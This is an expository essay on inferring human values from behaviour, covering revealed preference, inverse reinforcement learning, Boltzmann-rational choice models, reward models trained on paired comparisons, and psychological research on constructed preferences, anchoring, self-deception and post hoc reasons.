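# Learning what people value from their behaviour when they do not fully know their own values

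## Inferring what people want from what they do

Value inference tries to work out what people care about from what they do. Economists have practised it since the 1930s, and since about 2000 computer scientists have developed a version for machines that act on people's behalf. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives some typical users: labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, marketing analysts with coupon records, health researchers who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit when choosing treatments, and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots. All of them have a record of decisions but never directly observe the values behind those decisions.

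A value here is something a person cares about for its own sake. People often misjudge their own motives, which limits what can be learned from self-report, meaning what they say about their values or their reasons for a choice. Behaviour therefore looks attractive as evidence, but it can be hard to interpret because the same action can come from a value or from a mistake.

### Revealed preference

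In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states from the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". A preference in this sense is narrower than a value because it ranks two options without specifying whether the person wants either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

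*Revelation of Preferences* (Laffont, 2018) states that a rational consumer must prefer the bundle of goods he chose to any bundle that costs less. He passed up the cheaper bundle even though he could have bought it and had money left over.

Choices yield a ranking only if they are consistent. Economists formalise this requirement as the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who picks X when Y is available must never pick Y and reject X from another menu that contains both. Researchers can test this using choice data alone. A violation does not always mean that the person is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or go without. She politely goes without, but would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. Her choices are reasonable even though they violate the axiom,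 because "an apple" and "the last apple" are different options to a polite guest. An observer who records both as "apple" has already assumed, before inferring anything, that the difference does not matter to her.

Most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view. Behaviourists among them still treat preferences only as patterns in choice. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. Their best argument is that choices can also depend on beliefs. A choice between two sweets may express a simple liking, but a student's choice of degree depends on what she thinks it will lead to, so the choice alone cannot show what she prefers. People also have preferences about things they can never choose between, such as which lottery prize they will win. Finding out those preferences requires asking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the answer can be treated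 either as more behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. The difference matters a lot when what people say conflicts with what they do.

### Situations, rewards, policies and planners

A purchase can make sense on its own, but many choices make sense only as steps in a sequence. Suppose a woman has enrolled in an evening course and says she wants to finish it. Each evening she either studies or rests. One evening of study achieves little by itself, and its purpose is to help her finish the course weeks later.

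Economists and computer scientists describe such sequences with the same tool, the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, set out its parts. It has a set of situations (the technical term is states), for instance how far the woman has got with the course, and a set of actions, here studying and resting. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one situation to another. A reward function gives each situation and action a number, r(s, a), and researchers use it to represent what the agent values. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The agent tries to make the expected total

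r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. If finishing the course carries a reward of 10 and lies 20 evenings away, a discount factor of 0.9 per evening reduces it to about 1.2 tonight.

A policy specifies what the agent does, or how likely each action is, in each situation. The planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including any biases and limits in that process. Rawat and Rust write the planner as a function that takes rewards, beliefs about what leads to what, and the discount factor, and returns a policy. Their planner optimises perfectly, but a real person may procrastinate or misjudge the odds, so two people with identical values may behave quite differently.

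In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. The rewards for chess are easy to specify, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But nobody knows what numbers to use for scrambling an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust take from the machine-learning researcher Paul Christiano and his colleagues.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

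In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) offered three algorithms for it, two for when the observer knows the whole policy and one for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite record of behaviour. They assumed that the behaviour is optimal, but even then a large set of reward functions fits any given policy, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

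Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among reward functions. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the observer keeps only the reward functions under which the expert's policy is best, then looks among these for one with further desirable properties. Ng and Russell wanted the expert's policy to outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, which is a sensible heuristic, but no fact about the expert supports it. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to state how different goals trade off against each other, and treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features. A learner that accumulates the same feature totals as the expert will do as well as the expert whatever the true weights are, so the weights, which would show the driver's priorities, can stay unknown.

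Both methods assume that the expert's behaviour is clearly the best under some reward function. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes plainly bad, and the observer's list of features always leaves out something the expert cared about. Rawat and Rust credit these objections to Brian Ziebart and colleagues. The objections led researchers towards models in which people choose well most of the time, but not always.

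### Boltzmann rationality

The standard model of this kind is Boltzmann rationality. Better options are chosen more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their worth:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open in situation s. Q(s, a) stands for the reward that action a brings now plus the discounted rewards that the agent can expect afterwards. (Textbooks call this number a "value" too, which invites confusion.)

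The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the agent chooses the better option. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best option. If one of two options is better by 1, the agent takes it 52% of the time with β = 0.1, about 73% with β = 1, and about 95% with β = 3. Because β multiplies the difference in value, widening that difference has the same effect as raising β, so errors become rarer as the better option's advantage grows. This is a fair description of human error for many purposes, but it can't represent someone who errs in the same direction every time.

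Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir brought this formula into inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their observer starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates it as choices come in, so it ends with a range of more and less plausible answers instead of one. Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula differently. Of all the policies that match the expert's feature totals, they chose the most random one because it assumes the least beyond the data. Their method is called maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

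Economists had reached the Boltzmann model first. In the dynamic discrete choice models that John Rust developed in the 1980s from Daniel McFadden's earlier work on single choices, the chooser always takes the best option, counting a private bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see, attached to each option on each occasion. If these private shocks are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices look random to the observer, with exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. Kang proves that when the scales of shock and randomness match, the same reward function and discount factor give the same policy in both models, so nobody can tell the two models apart from a record of situations and actions.

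The mathematics may be the same, but the interpretation of a person's behaviour differs. In the economists' version, every choice was right for the chooser at that moment, whereas in Ramachandran and Amir's, the less-favoured choices were errors. Rawat and Rust also call the economists' assumptions about the shocks restrictive and admit that computational convenience is a main reason for them. The assumption that shocks are independent over time is the doubtful one for people, because the evenings in a bad week tend to resemble each other.

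### The evening course in numbers

Over 20 evenings the woman studies on 8 and rests on 12. The simplest analysis pools them, that is, it treats the 20 evenings as 20 repetitions of one situation. Let R(study) and R(rest) stand for the whole worth of each option to her, later benefits included. If one Boltzmann probability is divided by the other, the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

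R(study) − R(rest) = (1/β) × ln(8/12).

With β = 1, the inferred value of studying over resting is ln(8/12), or about −0.41, where "value" means only a preference between the two options. This estimate implies that she would, on balance, rather rest, which contradicts what she says.

This number is uncertain for two reasons. First, its size depends on β, which cannot be determined from these data. It would be −0.20 at β = 2 and −0.81 at β = 0.5, though it stays negative for any positive β. Second, 20 evenings is a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.30 to +0.49, which includes a mild preference for study. If she had studied on 80 evenings out of 200, the interval would run from −0.69 to −0.12, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the negative sign. To keep the example simple, suppose that 8 in 20 is her settled habit.

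The figure of −0.41 also combines the value she places on progress in the course with the tedium of studying, relative to resting. If the progress from one evening's work is worth 0.5 to her, then the evening itself, apart from that progress, must be worth 0.91 less to her than an evening on the sofa. So the negative total does not show that she is indifferent to the course.

The count of 8 and 12 may reflect what she wants, in which case she has been telling others, and herself, what a person like her ought to want. Or she may want what she says she wants, and something about those evenings kept her from acting on it. The count is consistent with both explanations. An assistant program that relied on the count would help her drop the course, while one that relied on her words would start sending reminders.

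### From comparisons to reward models

Many present-day AI systems depend on a special case of the same formula. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for ranking items from paired comparisons. In its modern notation, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))],

which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1. Only the difference R(A) − R(B) matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

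Developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model, a program that scores outputs by how much it predicts people will prefer them. They show a person two answers to the same question and record which one the person prefers. The reward model scores each answer, and the formula turns the two scores into a predicted probability for the recorded choice. Training adjusts the model to lower a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.27 and the penalty rises to 1.31. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that no person has seen.

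Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds a second stage, in which the reward model replaces the missing reward function. Developers adjust the system so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that people's comparisons of short video clips could train simulated robots and game-playing programs this way, and developers of chat assistants later made it a standard step.

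A reward model also learns something narrower than a value. It learns which of two outputs raters picked, and these choices are often made quickly and usually pooled over many raters. It also inherits the assumption about error. If raters regularly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the formula cannot treat this as a mistake, and confidence earns a higher score.

### Why infer values at all

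Asking people what they value is easier than inferring it from what they do, but most values show in trade-offs, and few people can say how much of one thing they would give up for another. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Google Maps, to their knowledge the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, which fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Drivers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and a questionnaire would not reveal how much weight they give each. Route recommendations based on the fitted function improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Rewards that engineers write by hand can miss such trade-offs without anyone noticing. In a racing study that Rawat and Rust cite, programs rewarded for lap time matched human speed but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way.

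A machine that imitates people learns which action they take in each situation and does the same, without inferring their values. For the woman, this would mean an assistant that plans study on 8 evenings out of 20, copying her lapses (if they are lapses). If the course moved to the mornings, it would have no behaviour to copy. A reward function can carry over to circumstances that nobody has observed, because a planner can work out which actions serve it there. In one experiment, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. A controller from a method built for imitation failed completely, while a reward function learned separately from the ant's original surroundings let it develop a new crawling gait.

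Some evidence suggests that this works for people too. Economists have estimated choice models on the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. A summary of the control group's habits would not have been enough to predict that change.

The advantage holds only if the inferred reward function is roughly right, which a perfect fit to past behaviour does not establish. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is always a reward function that fits perfectly. For the woman, this gives −0.92 for studying and −0.51 for resting, and the difference is again −0.41. So far, the inference has added nothing to a tally of her evenings. To add more, it would need evidence from other situations, or assumptions about how her rewards there relate to her rewards here, and wrong assumptions would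 give it the same weakness as imitation. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns from city traffic. If its reward function reflects peculiarities of city streets as well as the drivers' preferences, the car may drive well in the city but fail on a country road.

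## How a value can be hidden from the person who holds it

An observer can check an inferred reward function by asking the person about it. For example, the observer could tell the woman on the evening course that, judging by her record, she values studying 0.41 less than resting, and see whether she agrees. Her answer helps only if she knows what she values, and she might not know for any of four reasons. She may be unable to discover the value through introspection, which means examining her own thoughts and feelings. She may be able to discover it but never have tried. She may not form the value until somebody asks about it. Or she may describe the value wrongly because the true description is unwelcome.

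### Four cases

A man walks home past the market every day instead of taking the bus. He tells anyone who asks that he needs the exercise, and he believes it, but he walks because he values being among people. When the market closes for the winter, he takes the bus, even though he could walk a quiet path of the same length. This value reliably affects what he does, but he could discover it only as a neighbour would, by noticing when he walks and when he doesn't.

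A value can be hidden from the person who holds it simply because she has never examined it. Suppose a woman has moved twice for work and has never considered how much living near her sister matters to her. If a friend asks, she says at first that she has no idea, but after an evening's thought she says it matters more than her salary. Her past behaviour fits this answer, since she phones her sister every Sunday and last year turned down a good job abroad for reasons she never fully put into words.

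A town council surveys residents on how much extra tax they would pay to restore a wetland that few of them have visited. One resident writes £20. His preference was unformed until he read the survey, so he is neither lying nor misremembering. If the survey had first asked whether he would pay £50, he might have written £40, and nothing in his earlier behaviour would show which figure is right. Having written £20, he sticks to it when the subject comes up again.

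A father drives his daughter to tennis tournaments and says he does it for her happiness, but he cares more about the other parents' admiration. Being asked about his motives annoys him. When his daughter asks to give up tennis for hill walking, which she likes better but nobody watches, he finds reasons to object. He would give the same explanation in a private diary, so he is deceiving himself rather than lying. Unlike the market walker's mistake, his flatters him.

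All four people can sincerely give a misleading answer, so an observer cannot tell from one answer which case applies. But the definitions predict different results when the observer changes the conditions.

| State of the value | After more thought | When the question takes another form | When the truth stops being embarrassing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | The account stays wrong, or a new guess replaces it | Behaviour stays steady whatever the person says | No change |
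| Unexamined | The account moves towards past behaviour and settles | Much the same answer | No change |
| Unformed | The answer settles, at a point that depends on the first question | Different answers, until the person commits to one | No change |
| Self-deceived | The account becomes better defended | The same flattering answer | The account may move towards past behaviour |

Real cases mix these, since the father may also never have thought much about the matter. The tests can also interfere with each other. Asking the resident about the wetland leads him to form a view, and he will then try to be consistent with it. So an observer who wants to know whether wording matters has to try different wordings on different people.

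### Self-deception

The father's case is puzzling because deceiving someone normally requires knowing the truth and concealing it, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that to himself. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed an evolutionary explanation in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Deceiving others often benefits the deceiver, so people become good at spotting signs of lying, such as nervousness. Someone who believes his own false account doesn't show these signs. Natural selection should therefore favour people who keep some of their motives unconscious, because they hide them better from others. In 2011 Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel added two further advantages of self-deception. Sincere belief spares the deceiver the mental effort of lying, and others punish him less if they find out.

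Some critics doubt that people are good at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the laboratory experiments in 2006 and found that people told lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If people detect lies this poorly, liars gain little by fooling themselves first. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that most of these experiments have strangers judge each other with little at stake and no chance to ask questions, whereas family members have years to judge each other.

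The philosopher Alfred Mele rejects the puzzle itself. On his account, the father wants to think well of himself, so he notices his daughter's smiles on court and forgets her complaints in the car. He ends up with a false belief without ever having known the truth. If Trivers was right that the motive is stored unconsciously, an observer may see it when the father has nobody to impress. If Mele is right, no part of the father knows the truth, and sparing him embarrassment will help only if he also goes back over the evidence.

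### Preferences formed by the question

The wetland survey is an example of constructed preference, a preference that a person forms while someone is eliciting it. In their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic trace the idea to experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers. Slovic (1995) tells the history of these experiments in an earlier article of the same title.

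Slovic and Lichtenstein ran one of these experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In a typical pair of bets, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, or $2.25 at 25 cents a chip. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

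Someone with this pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prices the long shot at $4 and the safer bet at $3, yet prefers the safer bet. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $4, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3. She has then lost a dollar and holds neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

Economists tried hard to eliminate these preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work and designed their own study to remove them, but the reversals remained. Later teams eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That result is hard to interpret because people may have discovered what they preferred, or may only have learned to be consistent to avoid the penalties.

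Reversals most likely happen because the kind of question affects what people pay attention to. A price is a sum of money, so people setting one think mainly about how much money they could win. When the experimenters replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This explanation doesn't imply that choices reflect people's preferences more accurately than prices do.

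The same thing happens when lives are at stake. In a study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 67% of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other respondents saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. Two observers who each saw only one group's answers would confidently reach opposite conclusions about how people weigh lives against money.

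These respondents could still have cared about road deaths for their own sake long before anyone asked. However, they seem to have lacked a settled rate of exchange between lives and money. That rate is narrower than a value, but a reward function has to contain it.

### The anchoring experiments

If the form of a question can shape a preference, perhaps an irrelevant number, which psychologists call an anchor, can too. To test this, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Any answer might lead to a real purchase, and the rules gave the students a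 reason to answer honestly.

Students with social security numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than students with numbers below it. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they seemed to know which they wanted more without knowing how much they wanted either.

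Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. A buyer will readily accept a price below the range and refuse one above it. Within the range, she has to make a choice, and that choice becomes a precedent. If she has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, a better one must be worth more than $25. Her later answers are consistent with the first, but the first was arbitrary. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same three authors later concluded that one person can value an item at $10 or at $30 through historical accident. The experiment compared different people, but their numbers were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar tastes.

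The students might have been unsure how good the products were. The remaining five experiments avoided this problem by letting people sample an unpleasant experience first. In one, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. One group was then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another was asked about 50 cents, and a third was not asked. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, and the gap did not close over nine trials. All the groups wanted more for longer sounds, in about the same proportions.

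Larger payments did not remove the effect. When the sounds were ten times as long and the anchors were social security numbers, 90 students asked for $5.76 on average if their number was above the median and $3.55 if it was below. Competition did not remove the effect either. In auctions where the lowest bidders heard the noise and got paid for it, people who had started from an anchor of $1 earned 59 cents a sound, while those who had started from 10 cents earned 8 cents. Bids within each auction group drew closer together, but around that group's own arbitrary level.

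Another experiment gave 44 students three anchors in a row, each with a different noise. For the third noise, students whose anchors had fallen from 90 cents to 10 asked for 63 cents, while those whose anchors had risen from 10 cents to 90 asked for 45, so the first anchor had more influence than the latest. The last experiment did not involve money. Fifty-nine people chose between listening to noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those whose first question mentioned three minutes would put up with 162.

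The students in the high-payment experiment also ranked the noise among ordinary annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and their anchors made no significant difference to the ranking. So the anchors changed the price students put on the noise, but apparently not how bad they thought it was compared with other things. Ariely and colleagues also wrote that the shoppers in the first experiment either had no personal values for the products or could not retrieve them, but their results do not show which.

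Other researchers have had trouble repeating the shopping result. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, analysed selling prices from 79 students for six similar goods. The correlation between the random number and the price ran from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. When they asked students for buying prices instead, the correlations were close to zero, and for lotteries they found no effect. They worked in a laboratory rather than a classroom and used some different goods, which may explain part of the gap.

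In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) ran a preregistered experiment in which 316 people rolled a ten-sided die to set the anchor for a bottle of wine. The half with the higher numbers asked for €6.07 on average and the other half for €5.79, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued that another team had misread results consistent with the original study as a failure to replicate it.

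*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a statistical review of 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds, finds a large average effect, with a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between people given high and low anchors. But the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number or when participants have an incentive to answer well. The shopping experiment had both features, so its social security result is weak evidence that people lack settled prices for familiar goods. Preference reversals are better evidence that people construct their preferences, because economists who tried to eliminate these reversals kept finding them.

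### Whether there is anything to find

Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler applied to values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, just as people might report values that exist the way body temperature does, with some error. The second calls pitches as they are, just as people might know their values directly, the way they know the multiplication table. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, just as people might make up their values as they report them. The father and the market walker are evidence against the view that people always know their values directly. The other two views both have serious defenders.

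The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), treats values as real states that their owners cannot observe. He argues that people understand themselves with the same mental system they use to interpret other people's speech, actions and circumstances. This system has access to what they perceive, feel, picture and say silently in their heads, but not to their values or decisions. A person therefore knows his own values by interpretation, even though the knowledge feels immediate. The values still influence what he does, as the market walker's did.

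This argument shows at most that people cannot view their values directly. It does not show that they have definite values, and the road-safety answers suggest that sometimes they do not. Carruthers can reply that a value may be real without determining every trade-off. If he is right, there is a real value for the observer to learn, and observing more behaviour in more situations should bring the estimate closer to it. Self-report remains useful, but as the opinion of a biased observer who has watched one person for a very long time. Another observer with good records could sometimes know that person's values better than the person does.

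Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, denies in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) that people have a hidden layer of values and motives. He draws an analogy with vision. People seem to see a whole scene in sharp detail, but the eye picks up fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and the brain supplies the rest as they look around. He thinks motives work the same way. People answer questions about their motives fluently, but their answers shift with the wording, and they will even defend choices they did not make. Chater thinks the simplest explanation is that the mind improvises each answer, using memories of earlier answers as precedents. In his view, people have a consistent character because they keep following these precedents.

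Some answers resist manipulation, which is a problem for Chater. Random numbers greatly changed the price people put on a keyboard, but hardly anyone came to prefer the trackball, and people still ranked the noise the same among other annoyances. Something more stable than the latest question must keep these rankings steady. Chater could say that people improvise similar answers because the objects are the same, but a stable tendency to respond to those objects in that way is close to what most people mean by a value. Where he is right, an observer who asks a question partly creates the answer. Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should accept this and work as architects, who help people build a defensible view, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one. A machine that did the same would be partly responsible for the values it reported.

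The third view extends the behaviourist reading of revealed preference. It holds that to value something is just to behave, over many actual and possible situations, like someone who is pursuing it, and that no inner state is needed. The argument is that all evidence about what people value comes from what they do and say, so a state that made no difference to either would explain nothing. A value can still be hidden on this view, because few people keep track of their own behaviour. The woman on the evening course, for example, may never have counted her evenings.

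But behaviour can easily be orderly even when the choices behind it are arbitrary. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still, as a group, buy less of a good when its price rose, because fewer affordable baskets would contain much of it. Ariely and colleagues add that a person who remembered all her past choices and kept new ones consistent with them would pass the economists' test of consistency even if her first choice had been arbitrary. Someone who holds the pattern view can answer that a real value has to stay the same when the anchor or wording changes. That rules out the arbitrary cases, but it makes the value depend on what the person would have done in situations that nobody observed. It also gives the observer little basis for calling an action a mistake, except in the sense that it fits badly with the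 person's other actions.

These disagreements affect how an observer should represent what it learns. An anchor biases everyone who sees it in the same direction, and the Boltzmann model cannot represent that kind of error. An observer who saw only the 50-cent group would find sensible prices that rose with the length of the noise, but could not tell that they were 50% higher than the 10-cent group's.

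*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of using preferences as targets for AI systems, takes a position between Carruthers and Chater, holding that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values. On this view, a system should try to learn the considerations people bring to a decision, such as safety or fairness, as well as the choices they make. The paper also suggests recording some preferences as intervals instead of single numbers. If a shopper would pay anything from $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine, the interval would be accurate, whereas a reward function that put the bottle at $17.50 would specify a value that she does not know herself.

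## Reasons given after the choice

When the woman on the evening course rests on a Tuesday, an assistant program can ask her why. If she says she had a headache, the evening looks like a lapse, and if she says the subject bores her, it looks like a change of mind. Either answer would help if it were true, but people often make up a reason after they act and sincerely believe they are remembering it. Such a post hoc reason may or may not be what caused the choice.

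### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known demonstration. Posing as market researchers, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned position when giving their reasons, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually all said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. A larger survey, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found that people favoured the right-hand end.

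In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide", and across eight such cues the share of expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. People also made the opposite mistake of citing an influence that had no detectable effect. When some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, 55% of them wrongly said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

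Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain an action by working out what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, rather than by remembering what produced it. Fabric is a more plausible reason for liking a pair of stockings than its position on a table. If this is right, strangers who know only the bare facts should give the same explanations and make the same mistakes.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings.

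| Rating | Agreement between readers' reports and the true effects | Agreement between readers' reports and strangers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The numbers are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Readers correctly reported what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence, but the strangers did just as well, since everyone knows that grades ought to count there. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the true effects, and the strangers made much the same errors. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. If the woman says she rested because she was tired, and anyone would have guessed so, her answer may be true, but it does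 not show that she found it by looking inward.

### What averages can show about one person

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to detect. Each shopper saw only one arrangement of the table. The researchers could detect the effect of position only by adding up the choices of 52 shoppers, which no shopper could have done. Even without a position effect, about 13 of the 52 would have picked the right-most pair, so the totals cannot show which shoppers were influenced by position. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm also criticises researchers for inferring, from people's failure to name what the experimenter varied, that they do not understand their own behaviour.

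Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. They thought that several of the original studies had used the wrong statistical tests. The correlations in the table are weak evidence of ignorance. Each is based on only five pairs of averages, one per fact, so a figure of −0.31 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If clumsiness made half the readers like an applicant more and half like the applicant less, and each reported her own reaction correctly, the average effect would be zero and the averages would not show that the readers were right.

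Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further, arguing that their data are not sound evidence once one allows for the cues participants pick up about what the experimenter expects.

A deeper difficulty is that "why did you choose that pair?" can be a question about the shopper's thinking or about what caused it. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softer may be reporting her thought correctly, but she cannot report that it seemed softer because she handled it last. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection can fairly be expected to reveal only the process. Nisbett and Wilson accepted part of this,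 granting that people know their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. So even on their account, the woman may know that she wants to finish the course, although their doubts apply to her explanation of why she rested on Tuesday.

People explain their choices much better when those choices depend on things they deliberately compare. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work. Researchers can calculate the weight of each feature in her choices and compare these weights with the ones she reports. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, earlier research of this kind typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports higher correlations than these, and higher than a group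 of decision scientists had predicted, with averages from 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies. Between a third and a half of its participants also correctly identified their overall method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

These results contradict Nisbett and Wilson less than they seem to, because Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate about noticeable and plausible influences. For example, a tenant knows that she looked at the rent, but she is unlikely to know that a flat appealed to her because she saw it last.

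### Swapped photographs

The stocking study could show that shoppers as a group overlooked the influence of position, but not that any individual shopper gave a false reason. A group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to detect false reasons in individuals. Their reply to critics, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), presented the method as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists cited constantly but had not turned into a research programme.

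In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it.

After excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, Johansson and colleagues had 354 swaps to analyse. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. The researchers later explained the trick and let people look back through their pictures and point out any that might have been swapped. Including these later claims, people caught no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

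People missed swaps between faces that looked quite different as often as swaps between faces that looked alike. Those who could look for as long as they liked did somewhat better, but still caught at most 27% of the swaps at the time. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap if anyone had tried it. The same laboratory later let people taste jams and smell teas, then secretly switched the samples. People caught no more than a third of those swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

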